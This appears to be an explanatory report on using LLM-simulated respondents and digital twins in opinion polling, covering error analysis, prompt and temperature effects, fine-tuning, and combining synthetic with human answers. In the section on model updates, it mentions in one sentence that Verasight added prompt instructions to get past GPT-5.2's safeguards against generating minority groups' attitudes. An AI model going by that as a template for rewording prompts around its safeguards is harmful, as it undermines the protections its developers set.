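Researchers can test whether the errors come from the LLM or the method by having several LLMs simulate the same people's answers to the same questions, then comparing the direction of the errors. If one LLM overstates support for a policy by 10 points and another gets it right, a pollster can switch to the second. If every LLM overstates it by about 10 points, the cause must be something they have in common, such as their training text or the profiles. Comparing the average size of the errors isn't enough,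 because two LLMs can both miss by 7 points on average while erring in opposite directions on every question.

Averaging the estimates of two LLMs is a quick way to check whether they share errors. If their errors are equally large and unrelated, they partly cancel and the typical error falls by about 29%, but if the errors are identical, it doesn't fall at all. Morris and colleagues tried this in Verasight's THESEUS system by combining a GPT model with Claude. The overall error hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the two LLMs share the remaining biases. That is probably right, but the combination could also have been no better than GPT alone if Claude's errors were unrelated to GPT's and about 1.7 times as large.

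Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) compared a survey of 420 Silicon Valley coders and developers with synthetic answers from five LLMs, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The synthetic answers looked technically plausible but leaned towards replicability and harmonisation. Ratto, by contrast, found that different LLMs could misrepresent the same group in different directions. Switching LLMs may therefore change which groups a synthetic survey misrepresents without making the survey reliable.

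### Newer LLMs in Verasight's tests

Verasight's series of reports covers several generations of OpenAI's LLMs. In the first report, Morris gave the same personas to several of them and compared their answers on Trump's approval with those of 1,500 people. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points. With five answer options, about 10% of the synthetic respondents would have to change their answer to match the human results in the best case, and 57% in the worst. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap LLM, was the most accurate, ahead of the newer and more capable o3 and GPT-5.

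The prompt may have put the more capable LLMs at a disadvantage. Its instruction was to give the "most likely" answer for each persona, and an LLM that follows this instruction more closely will choose less common answers less often. GPT-4o-mini also looks a little better than it is, because Verasight picked it as the winner after seeing the human answers. If six LLMs are equally good, but chance makes their measured errors vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the one with the lowest measured error will look about 2.5 points better than it really is.

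Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, compared four set-ups:

- the best LLM from the first report, with basic personas
- the same LLM, with step-by-step reasoning and each person's voting record
- GPT-5, with the same reasoning and voting record
- GPT-5, with all of this and each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs.

A different set-up was best on each of the three questions. This could easily happen by chance. If the four set-ups were equally good, three different ones would come out best about 38% of the time. GPT-5 with all the extra information came within a point of the human result on the vote for Congress, but it was the least accurate of the four on Trump's approval. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a dependable gain from GPT-5, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse either.

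The immigration question offered only two answers, deporting most undocumented immigrants or giving most of them a path to legal status. The 11.3-point error on each therefore moves the gap between them by almost 23 points, enough to turn an even split into 61–39. Adding the opinion of tariffs made the synthetic answers match individuals' own answers more often, but it didn't correct the overall percentages and sometimes made them worse.

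For the test with questions from outside researchers, published in January 2026, Verasight used the newer GPT-5.2. The average error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care. Individual questions varied far more:

| Subject of the question | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Restricting Black Lives Matter protests | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 |
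| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 |
| Responsibility for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| Trends in customer service | 27 |
| Whether workers who know AI are less likely to lose their jobs | 29 |
| Experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 |

The theme park result helps separate the effect of partisanship from that of familiarity. In the THESEUS experiment, the most partisan questions were also the most familiar. The park doesn't exist, so the LLM is unlikely to have read polls about it. But each persona included the person's 2024 vote, which is presumably a strong predictor of who would want to go. A new question can therefore still be easy for an LLM if the answers follow party lines. The worst results were mostly on questions about experiences and beliefs that can't be inferred from a person's politics and demographics.

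Verasight also concluded that GPT-5.2 tends to make answers look more evenly spread than they are. For every 10-point increase in the real percentage, the LLM's estimate rose by only 8.2 points on average. But this is an average across many answer options, so it can hide estimates that are too extreme. Suppose 60% of people say yes to each of ten questions, and an LLM estimates 100% for five of them and 10% for the other five. Its estimates average 55%, which is closer to an even split than the real 60%, but each estimate is more lopsided than the real result.

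The clearest comparison over time is on Trump's approval, which Verasight tested repeatedly. In the first report, the best LLM put approval at 39%, disapproval at 60% and "don't know" at about 0%. The human figures were 42%, 55% and 3%, so the average error was 3.7 points. THESEUS, which used GPT-5.4, had an average error of 2.1 points on the same categories, but it also had better information about each respondent and a different prompt. The LLM itself may have contributed little to the improvement, since GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini were about equally accurate.

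### Wording, answer order and chance

Researchers can ask an LLM to answer as a person, to predict how the person would answer, or to give a probability for each option. Verasight's first prompt told the LLM to act as a substitute for a human respondent. Its prompt for the outside questions asked for a prediction, and THESEUS asked for probabilities. Bisbee and colleagues found that even minor changes in wording altered the distribution of ChatGPT's answers.

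The zoning question from Verasight's first test shows how a prompt can affect an LLM's answers. Among people, 28% wanted to limit zoning rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% weren't sure. The LLM's figures were 59%, 41% and 0%. It overstated only the support for limiting the rules, although Verasight describes it as exaggerating both sides. Asking for the most likely answer can explain the missing "not sure" responses, but it can't explain why most of the LLM's answers favored limiting the rules when more people wanted to keep them.

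Asking the LLM to reason step by step brought the largest improvement in the THESEUS experiment, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. The prompt told the LLM to start with the person's party and ideology, then consider their vote, demographics and interest in the news. Morris and colleagues think this kept the LLM using the profile as it answered a long batch of questions. Some of the gain may come from fixing a problem caused by batching. That would help explain why a more general instruction to think step by step didn't reliably help in the 2025 tests, where the LLM answered fewer questions.

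Some LLMs also have a thinking mode that works through a problem before answering. Kinzinger (2026) built twins from answers in SOEP, a long-running German household survey, and tested them on answers left out of their profiles. Thinking mode improved the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, but not the accuracy. The highest accuracy under any combination of settings was 78.8%, and the highest correlation was 0.59. If thinking mainly helps twins rank people by their answers, it may be useful for finding a policy's strongest supporters but not for estimating how many people support it.

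Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always help. Morris added the personas and real answers of 50 randomly chosen people, hoping that the LLM would pick up patterns missing from its training text. The average error rose from 4 points to 6, and the correlation between the LLM's results for demographic groups and the real ones fell from 0.93 to 0.81. If 42% of people approve of the president, the share who approve in a random sample of 50 has a standard error of 7 points, so an LLM that copies the balance of the examples also copies their sampling error.

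The order of the answer options can also shift a result. If a researcher runs a two-option question in both orders, half the difference between the results shows the size of the effect. Reversing the list is less useful on a five-point scale because the middle option stays in the middle, so it can't remove a preference for that position.

LLMs also have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects their answers. If *p* is the LLM's original probability for an option and *T* is the temperature, the new probability is

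***p*^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*^(1/*T*)**, with the sum taken over all options.

A temperature of 1 leaves an LLM's answer probabilities unchanged. If the LLM gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, a temperature of 0.5 raises "yes" to 69%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 55%. As the temperature approaches 0, "yes" approaches 100%, so a researcher who chooses a very low temperature to make the answers repeatable also removes the minority view. AM 920 The Answer says the variability of LLMs is awkward for research but helps them imitate many different people.

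At a temperature of 1, chance affects toplines much less than individual answers. If each of 1,000 twins has a 60% chance of saying yes, about 48% of them will give a different answer on a second run, but the topline will usually move by only a point or two. The effect of wording doesn't average out across twins, because they all get the same prompt. Suppose several equally reasonable prompts produce toplines with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run of 1,000 twins also has a chance error of about 1.5 points, so the combined error is √(3² + 1.5²), or about 3.4 points. A margin of error that includes both would be about 6.6 points, instead of 3 for chance alone, before allowing for any error that all the prompts share.

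That gives researchers many ways to improve their results without meaning to. Morris and colleagues describe the choice of LLM and prompt as a "garden of forking paths", a statistician's phrase for the many defensible choices that lead to different results. In their test, the set-up that did best on the vote for Congress did worst on Trump's approval. A set-up that a company has tuned to reproduce the last election may therefore be a poor choice for measuring opinion.

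### When the LLM changes

Companies update their LLMs, sometimes without changing the name that users see. Bisbee and colleagues got significantly different results from the same ChatGPT prompt over three months. An update can also make it necessary to change the prompt. When Verasight switched to GPT-5.2, it had to add instructions to get past safeguards against generating the attitudes of minority groups. Because both the LLM and the prompt changed, a comparison with Verasight's earlier results can't isolate the effect of the update.

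Updates are a particular problem for tracking polls, which ask the same question every month to measure change. With a synthetic tracker,

**measured change = real change + (new LLM's error − old LLM's error)**.

If approval falls from 41% to 38% in the same month as an LLM update, the update could account for the whole drop. A pollster can check by rerunning last month's survey with the new LLM. If that also gives 38%, the drop came from the update. The check doesn't show which LLM is more accurate.

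Researchers can avoid the problem by storing a copy of an LLM whose developer publishes its files. Others can then repeat the study exactly. But a stored LLM has no information about events after its training, so its twins will give much the same answers every month unless the profiles or the prompt supply new facts. Updating the LLM lets it take in newer text but makes the measure less consistent. Human surveys also change over time, but pollsters can control most of those changes by keeping the same wording and recruiting in the same way.

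### Training an LLM on survey data

Instead of searching for a better prompt, researchers can change the LLM itself. Fine-tuning means training a finished LLM further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. For opinion research, each example consists of a survey question, a description of a group and the percentages of that group who gave each answer. The training repeats four steps:

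1. Give the LLM the description and the question.
2. Read the probability it assigns to each answer.
3. Calculate a loss, a number that measures how far these probabilities are from the real percentages.
4. Adjust the LLM slightly to reduce the loss.

A common choice of loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *p* for the real share of people who chose an answer and *q* for the LLM's probability, it is

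**loss = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)**, summed over the answers.

Suppose 60% of a group support a bill, 30% oppose it and 10% aren't sure. An LLM that gives these answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% has a loss of 0.35, while one that gives them 55%, 30% and 15% has a loss of 0.01. The loss is 0 only if every probability is right. It grows without limit as the LLM's probability approaches 0 for an answer that some people chose, so training heavily penalises an LLM for giving almost no probability to "not sure" or an unpopular option. In the usual type of LLM, each training step raises or lowers an answer's score in proportion to *p* − *q*, so the answers with the largest errors get the largest corrections.

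Rewarding an LLM for matching individuals would have the opposite effect, since it favours always giving the most likely answer. Training on one person's answer at a time can still work if the loss depends on the probability the LLM assigned to that answer. Averaged over many people, the target is the same as when training on the group's percentages, though the training is noisier.

In 2025, Suh and colleagues published SubPOP, a dataset for this kind of training. It has 3,362 questions, mostly from Pew's own panel, with results for roughly 20 groups per question, or about 70,000 sets of results in all. Fine-tuning on SubPOP reduced the distance between the LLMs' answers and people's by up to 46% compared with prompting alone, and the gains carried over to surveys and groups that weren't in the training data. If that best-case reduction applied to Verasight's average error of 14.5 points,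 about 8 points would remain.

A question can be absent from the training data and still resemble one that is there. Pollsters have asked about abortion and gun control in dozens of ways, so training an LLM on some of these questions helps it a lot in predicting answers to the others. Kim and Lee tested two versions of the task with an LLM they fine-tuned on General Social Survey answers from 1972 to 2021. When it filled in results for years in which the survey had left a question out, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the real percentages. For questions that the training data didn't include in any year, the correlation was 0.67. Morris quotes a stricter measure from the same work, which found that only about 12% of the estimates for these unasked questions were within 3 points of the real percentage.

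Researchers have also tried training LLMs on news instead of survey answers, because a model trained on what a group reads and watches may pick up that group's opinions, including those about recent events. According to Morris, Chu and colleagues considerably improved predictions of public opinion this way, but the correlation with real answers was still only about 0.4.

Morris and colleagues accept that fine-tuning might reduce THESEUS's errors, but argue that for new events a pollster would have to run original surveys to get the training data, which defeats the purpose. This is too pessimistic about some kinds of error. If an LLM exaggerates group differences or ignores "not sure" on almost every topic, fine-tuning on old surveys can reduce those errors, and the correction may carry over to a question about last week's news. Fine-tuning should therefore help most with errors that recur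 across topics and least with predicting opinions about new events, which old surveys don't cover.

### Will better LLMs close the gap?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger LLMs than Claude Opus 4.6 by December 2026, so Pew's result may already understate what twins can do. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may imitate people's answers more accurately in time, but adds that polling means asking real people for their views. The Ash Center at Harvard is optimistic about what LLMs could add. LLMs are trained on what millions of people have written, and researchers can ask them new questions, generate more data on groups too small to survey well, and immediately follow up on the reasoning behind an answer.

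Tests of stronger LLMs give this view limited support. The relative accuracy of Park's interview twins rose only from 85% to 88% with Claude Opus 5.5. The true gain was likely larger, because the questions the team dropped for overlapping with the interview were probably easier. Verasight's GPT-6-sol forecasts for the Senate races were still less accurate than the polling averages. Verasight didn't publish forecasts from an older LLM for the same races, so this test can't show whether GPT-6-sol is better than earlier LLMs.

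The disagreement is partly about where the remaining error comes from. Let *x* be the real percentage, *t* the LLM's estimate and *m* the best estimate that anyone could make from the profiles and everything published so far. Then

***t* − *x* = (*t* − *m*) + (*m* − *x*)**.

A better LLM can reduce *t* − *m*, the error from using the available information badly, but not *m* − *x*, the error from missing information. If most of the error comes from missing information, progress in AI won't make synthetic surveys a substitute for asking people.

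Much of the information needed to predict individuals' answers seems to be missing. The conventional model that Peng's team trained on people's real answers also predicted individuals poorly, so the weakness wasn't specific to LLMs. Toplines leave more room for improvement, because an LLM can estimate the share of people who hold a view without identifying which people hold it. The SubPOP result suggests that LLMs use the available information badly. Fine-tuning brought their estimates closer to the real percentages without giving them any answers to the test questions, so part of the original error must have been avoidable.

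Using a more capable LLM may not be enough to remove that avoidable error. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate overall than its smaller version, and Morris found GPT-4o-mini more accurate than GPT-5. Park's twins were still too rational even with Claude Opus 5.5 and the fullest profiles. Developers mostly train LLMs to give correct and useful answers, whereas a twin sometimes has to be wrong, inconsistent or unsure in the same way as the person it copies. An LLM can get much better at mathematics or programming without getting better at this. Training designed for survey prediction looks more promising, though it depends on pollsters continuing to run surveys for the LLM to learn from.

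Kinzinger is more optimistic about market research and concludes that the main limits on twins are now the number of survey items, the choice of LLM and a few decisions about how to build them. Kinzinger bases this on the twins' predictions of left-out answers from the same survey that supplied their profiles. Predicting those answers is probably easier than predicting opinions on a new topic.

A direct test of progress would give several generations of LLMs the same profiles, prompt and questions, and plot their errors. Verasight's series can't provide this because its questions, prompts and personas changed along with the LLMs. Pew could run such a test on its panel with the prompt it has published, but Pew would need new questions because newer LLMs may have been trained on the human results from its original test.

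## Using synthetic answers alongside real ones

A pollster who surveys some real people can use their answers to correct the twins' errors. The twins can then be wrong on average, as long as they give some indication of how different people answer. Combining the two sets of answers can make a human survey more precise for little extra money.

### How a human sample corrects the twins

Suppose a polling company puts a new question to 1,000 people chosen at random, and has profiles of another 100,000 people from the same population. It generates a twin's answer for everyone in both groups. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for combining real data with predictions from any machine-learning system. With *y* for a person's answer and *t* for the twin's (1 for yes, 0 for no), the estimate is

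**average *t* in the large group + average (*y* − *t*) in the surveyed group**.

Suppose 56% of the large group's twins answer yes. In the surveyed group, 42% of the people answer yes but 55% of their twins do, so the twins' figure is 13 points too high. Subtracting those 13 points from 56% gives an estimate of 43%.

Systematic error in the twins' answers cancels out. If the LLM's bias towards yes were 10 points larger, 66% of the large group's twins and 65% of the surveyed group's twins would say yes. The correction would grow from 13 points to 23, and the estimate would still be 43%. Because both groups come from the same population, their twins have the same expected average. The estimate adds one group's twin average and subtracts the other's, so its expected value is the expected average of people's real answers, however wrong the twins are.

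The sum can be rearranged as 42 + (56 − 55) = 43 to show what the twins contribute. The yes rate is slightly lower among the surveyed people's twins than among twins in general, which suggests that the random draw included slightly too few people inclined to say yes. The estimate corrects for this by adding one point to the human result. The human answers determine the overall level of the estimate, and the twins only reduce its sampling error.

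Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that survey statisticians have long used this logic for averages. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method independently and found that its margins of error were valid. An earlier way of correcting predictions was valid only under very strong assumptions.

The correction depends on the human sample. If a panel has too many civically active people even after weighting, the estimate will have the same bias. The two groups must also represent the same population, with profiles that record the same facts in the same way. Otherwise the twins' errors could differ between the groups and not fully cancel.

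### How much precision the twins add

If the twins' answers had nothing to do with people's, the one-point adjustment in the example would be pure noise. The pollster can limit the noise by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ:

**estimate = average *y* + λ × (average *t* in the large group − average *t* in the surveyed group)**

A weight of 0 ignores the twins. Let *a* be the standard deviation of people's answers, *b* that of the twins' answers, *r* the correlation between twin and person, and *n* the number of people surveyed. With so many twins that the large group's average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

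**(*a*² − 2λ*rab* + λ²*b*²) / *n***.

This variance is smallest when λ = *ra*/*b*, where it equals *a*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. Without twins it would be *a*²/*n*, so the twins reduce it by a factor of 1 − *r*². The survey is then as precise as an ordinary one with *n*/(1 − *r*²) respondents, which statisticians call the effective sample size. The table shows the result for 1,000 real people and a question whose answers split evenly.

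| Correlation between twin and person | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 1,190 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 1.4 |

Peng and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.2 for their twins, which gives a gain of 42 respondents. Pew would pay 42 panelists about $460, so the twins would hardly be worth the effort. With a correlation of 0.7, they would replace 961 respondents, whom Pew would pay about $10,600. The gain grows with the square of the correlation, so small improvements matter much more for twins that are already good.

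Giving the twins full weight (λ = 1) can make the estimate less precise than using no twins at all. If the twins' answers vary as much as people's, full weight multiplies the estimate's variance by 2(1 − *r*). At a correlation *r* of 0.2, that factor is 1.6, so a survey of 1,000 people is only as precise as a survey of 625 without twins.

The supply of digital twins is also limited, because each one needs a real person with a long profile. If Pew surveys half of its 10,000 panelists, only 5,000 are left for the large group, and the twins' average then has as much sampling error as the survey. With *n* people surveyed and *N* in the large group, the variance is multiplied by 1 − *r*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*). At a correlation of 0.7, 5,000 respondents would give the same precision as about 6,600 without twins, compared with 9,800 if the number of twins were unlimited. A census file can supply millions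 of demographic personas, but their answers usually correlate less with individuals' answers.

### Results from real surveys

Broska, Howes and van Loon brought the method into sociology in 2025 under the name "mixed subjects design", which treats LLM answers as one kind of subject and people as the other. Wei and Zhu tested it on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey, a large government survey. Their large group came from the American Community Survey, which had more than three million records for each year they used. They based each prediction on about a dozen facts that both sources contain, such as age, race, education, occupation and income.

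They compared LLMs with ordinary statistical models trained on people's real answers. The table gives the average gain in effective sample size when estimating the average answer.

| Source of the predictions | Opinion questions | Health questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Model trained on the same survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best LLM | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents, so the best LLM added the equivalent of about 100 people and the best ordinary model about 270. The gain was much larger on a few questions, reaching 21% to 23% for computer use, marijuana legalisation, home ownership and social class, but it was small for many social and political attitudes. Gains were also usually smaller for regression coefficients.

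LLMs did better than ordinary models when there was little real data to train the ordinary models on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. An ordinary model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. An LLM could therefore be the better choice for a question that no survey has asked before. But self-rated health was one of the most predictable subjects in the study, and surveys have asked about it for decades, so the LLM may do worse on a new question.

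The LLMs in this test were small or old by late-2026 standards, and longer profiles would give them more information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests how much a better LLM could gain from short descriptions. In it, 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, answered 15 attitude questions. The participants' known traits explained about 19% of the variation in their real answers, so an LLM that used those traits perfectly would make a survey of 1,000 people about as precise as a survey of 1,240. The two LLMs' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer of people with the same traits. That implies a correlation of only about 0.25 with individuals' own answers, and an effective sample of about 1,070. Better LLMs could raise that to about 1,240, but going much higher would take more information about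 each person.

Slides published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, report a larger gain in an example on diet. Adding 10,000 LLM answers to those of 100 people increased the effective sample size by about 15%, to the equivalent of about 115 people. The slides also note that people with identical demographic profiles eat very differently and that the LLMs couldn't tell them apart.

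In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues used two panel surveys to examine how to divide a fixed number of human answers between training the LLM and correcting it. The same answers can't simply be used for both. An LLM trained on a person's answer will seem more accurate when tested on that answer than it is for other people, so the correction would be too small. Wei and Zhu avoided this with their ordinary models by splitting the survey into parts. They trained a model on all parts but one, predicted the answers in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part.

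*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines how to divide human answers between questions. An LLM might predict fairly well who would pay extra for an oat-milk latte but give nearly everyone the same view on banning gas stoves, so the second question needs more real respondents. If the correlations between the LLM's predictions and people's real answers were 0.7 and 0.2, the best split of 2,000 human answers would be about 840 and 1,160. The total variance would be only about 2% lower than with an even split, and a firm usually doesn't know the correlations until it has surveyed people.

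### Testing questionnaires

Before a survey goes out, a pollster can have an LLM fill it in many times under different personas. According to Rothschild and colleagues, this can reveal ambiguous wording, questions that take too long, and broken skip patterns, such as a question about a spouse that also goes to single people. This use carries relatively little risk because the synthetic answers never reach the published results.

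Finding a broken skip pattern doesn't require realistic answers, since a program that chose answers at random would also find it if it ran often enough. Finding confusing questions is harder, because the LLM would have to be confused by the same things as people. Twins tend to know too much, so they may easily answer a question whose technical terms would puzzle a third of the public.

NORC, the University of Chicago research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, has tested whether LLMs could help with open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words. The aim was to try out questions more quickly and cheaply than interviews allow. *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024) found that the synthetic answers were quite different from real ones. *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* (Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner, 2025), a follow-up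 with about 1,000 real responses and several LLMs, was more hopeful, with the words "But, they can" above its title. Its slides support using LLMs only if their answers closely match what people write, and a pollster has to collect human answers to check that.

### Filling in missing answers

Respondents skip questions, and pollsters leave some out to keep surveys short. LLMs get some of their best results when filling these gaps, as in Kim and Lee's test, where the model had real answers to the same question from other years.

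Using twins to fill in missing answers within a survey is riskier, because analysts use the completed data to study how opinions relate to one another. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) warns that a close match with people's answers doesn't guarantee that these analyses will be valid. Suppose 20% of each party skip a question about a bill, and among those who answer, 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats oppose it. If the twins fill in each missing answer with the party's majority view, opposition becomes 68% among Republicans and 32% among Democrats. The difference between the parties grows from 20 points to 36, even though each filled-in answer is the best available guess.

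Rothschild and colleagues consider this use more consequential than pretesting, and riskiest for groups with few or no real respondents. People also rarely skip questions at random. Those who refuse to state their income may differ from people with the same profile who answer, and comparing twins with the people who answered won't reveal that difference.

A pollster can avoid this problem by choosing at random which questions each respondent skips. Wei and Zhu suggest asking everyone a core set of questions and giving each remaining question to a random subset of respondents. Because that subset represents the whole sample, its answers can be used to correct the twins' answers for everyone else. This shortens the survey without relying on the twins to be right.

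### Exploring ideas before fieldwork

Companies often have more product ideas or slogans than they can afford to test. *Aplaud* (2026) describes a growing use of LLM answers as a first step before paying for more data collection. Choosing between ideas is easier than estimating support for them, because an error that raises every idea's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. But errors in synthetic answers vary a lot from question to question, and probably from idea to idea.

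Suppose 50% of people like one slogan and 46% like another. If the twins' error on each has a standard deviation of 7 points and the two errors are unrelated, the better slogan will score higher with the twins about 66% of the time. It would score higher about 71% of the time in a survey that asked 100 people about each slogan, which would cost about $900 at Verasight's prices. The twins are cheaper and do better than chance, so they could still be useful for cutting down a long list. But a company that tests only the ideas that score well with the twins won't find out which good ones it dropped.

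Political parties are interested too. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who has studied when parties can use simulated focus groups. A focus group is meant to show how people talk about an issue and where they disagree, but LLMs tend to understate disagreement. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that synthetic respondents' answers varied along about five independent dimensions, while people's answers varied along nearly ten. It advises against using synthetic respondents as individual twins or as a guide to differences within a segment. A campaign could still use a simulated group to rehearse a moderator's questions, since the answers wouldn't need to be nearly as realistic.

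### The case for selling twins

YouGov launched Parallax, a product that combines digital twins with real surveys, on 8 July 2026. Each twin copies a member of YouGov's panel, which has more than 30 million members worldwide. Clients get answers from the twins in seconds. They can then ask real people some or all of the same questions, with results in as little as 30 minutes. Those people can be the panel members the twins copy or a new sample.

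YouGov accepts much of the criticism of synthetic surveys. "We've been sceptical about synthetic data, and we were right to be," its chief executive, Stephan Shakespeare, said at the launch. The company argues that synthetic answers without good data behind them can't have a margin of error or reliably track changes in opinion. It stresses that its profiles are updated frequently and that clients can check the results. It recommends Parallax for one-off studies, such as concept tests, but says Parallax can't replace tracking studies, which supply most of YouGov's revenue.

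Surveying the people whose twins answered gives a client the data needed for prediction-powered inference. But checking a few questions doesn't validate the others, because errors varied widely between questions in Verasight's tests. Checking five questions picked at random gives a rough idea of the average error over the whole study, but doesn't show which of the other answers are wrong. The margin of error applies only to questions that people have answered. The free YouGov demonstration gives twins' answers without any automatic check against people.

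YouGov has also published a validation study. According to a machine-written summary of its announcement, the company compared 1,008 twins with 693 panelists. On a five-point scale, the twins came within one point of their person's answer 90% of the time, compared with 78% for twins with only basic profile data. The rate was also 90% on a topic their profiles didn't cover. The twins matched the exact answer 58% of the time.

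Coming within one point on a five-point scale is an easy test to pass. A program that always answered 3 would pass for everyone except people who chose 1 or 5. It would score 60% if answers were spread evenly, and 90% if only 10% of people chose the extremes. The improvement from 78% shows that the richer profiles contain useful information, but not whether the remaining errors cancel out in topline results.

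Electric Twin, another seller, makes a bolder claim. In CMOtech UK, a trade publication, the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna describes a study in which the answers of its simulated respondents fell within the range of real people's answers on most questions. He adds that simulated respondents "don't fatigue, don't forget and don't give in to social bias". Real respondents do all three, which makes human surveys less accurate. But LLMs learn partly from what people have said in public, where the pressure to give acceptable answers is at least as strong as in a survey, so they could easily reproduce the social bias.

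### Researchers who want people to remain the source

NORC says in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. It doesn't oppose using AI in surveys. Lerner (2024), in *The Promise & Pitfalls of AI-Augmented Survey Research*, calls the tools exciting but argues that LLMs can't fully capture the nuances of behaviour that surveys exist to explore. NORC has a stake in this because it runs a survey panel, AmeriSpeak. Verian, a social research firm, argues that synthetic samples can't replace real voices, especially in research that informs public policy or democratic decisions. This objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether the public had a say, so a more accurate LLM wouldn't resolve it.

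Allen Porter makes a similar point about campaigns in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*. He imagines a campaign manager who asks an LLM, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The answer may be right, but no voter gave it. Porter worries most about answers that sound reasonable, since nobody would act on absurd ones. He thinks synthetic respondents are riskier in politics than in stable consumer markets, where last year's opinions are still a good guide. A campaign could reduce the risk by surveying a few hundred voters that morning and using their answers to correct the synthetic ones.

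### What pollsters should disclose

A reader can't judge a mixed survey without knowing how many of its answers came from people. Suppose a company surveys 500 people, adds 9,500 twins and advertises a poll of 10,000. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 1 point. If the correlation between twins and people is 0.2 and the company combines the answers correctly, the effective sample size is about 520 and the true margin is 4.3 points. If it pools all 10,000 answers equally, the result will contain 95% of the twins' systematic error.

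The disclosure rules that Rothschild and colleagues drew up for the American Association for Public Opinion Research address this directly. They list three required disclosures:

- the tasks for which the researchers used AI
- the number of human respondents
- how the researchers validated the AI's work and what human oversight it had.

They recommend further documentation for studies that others may want to reproduce or audit. They also want researchers to distinguish clearly between human and AI data. They prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because nobody has drawn a sample. Researchers haven't agreed on whether AI answers can ever count as public opinion.

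The association's executive council commissioned and accepted the report, but the report states that its opinions are its authors' and not necessarily the council's. It is addressed to people who create surveys, not to vendors of AI tools and synthetic answers. A company that sells only synthetic answers could therefore consider itself outside the report's scope, although its customers may publish the results as polls. YouGov has called for industry standards and public validation, according to the summary of its validation study.

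Readers can't tell from the number of human respondents how much the twins changed the result. Wei and Zhu suggest reporting the human-only estimate next to the combined one. If the two differ by much more than sampling error can explain, the likely cause is that the surveyed group doesn't match the large one, or that the pollster combined the human and synthetic answers incorrectly.
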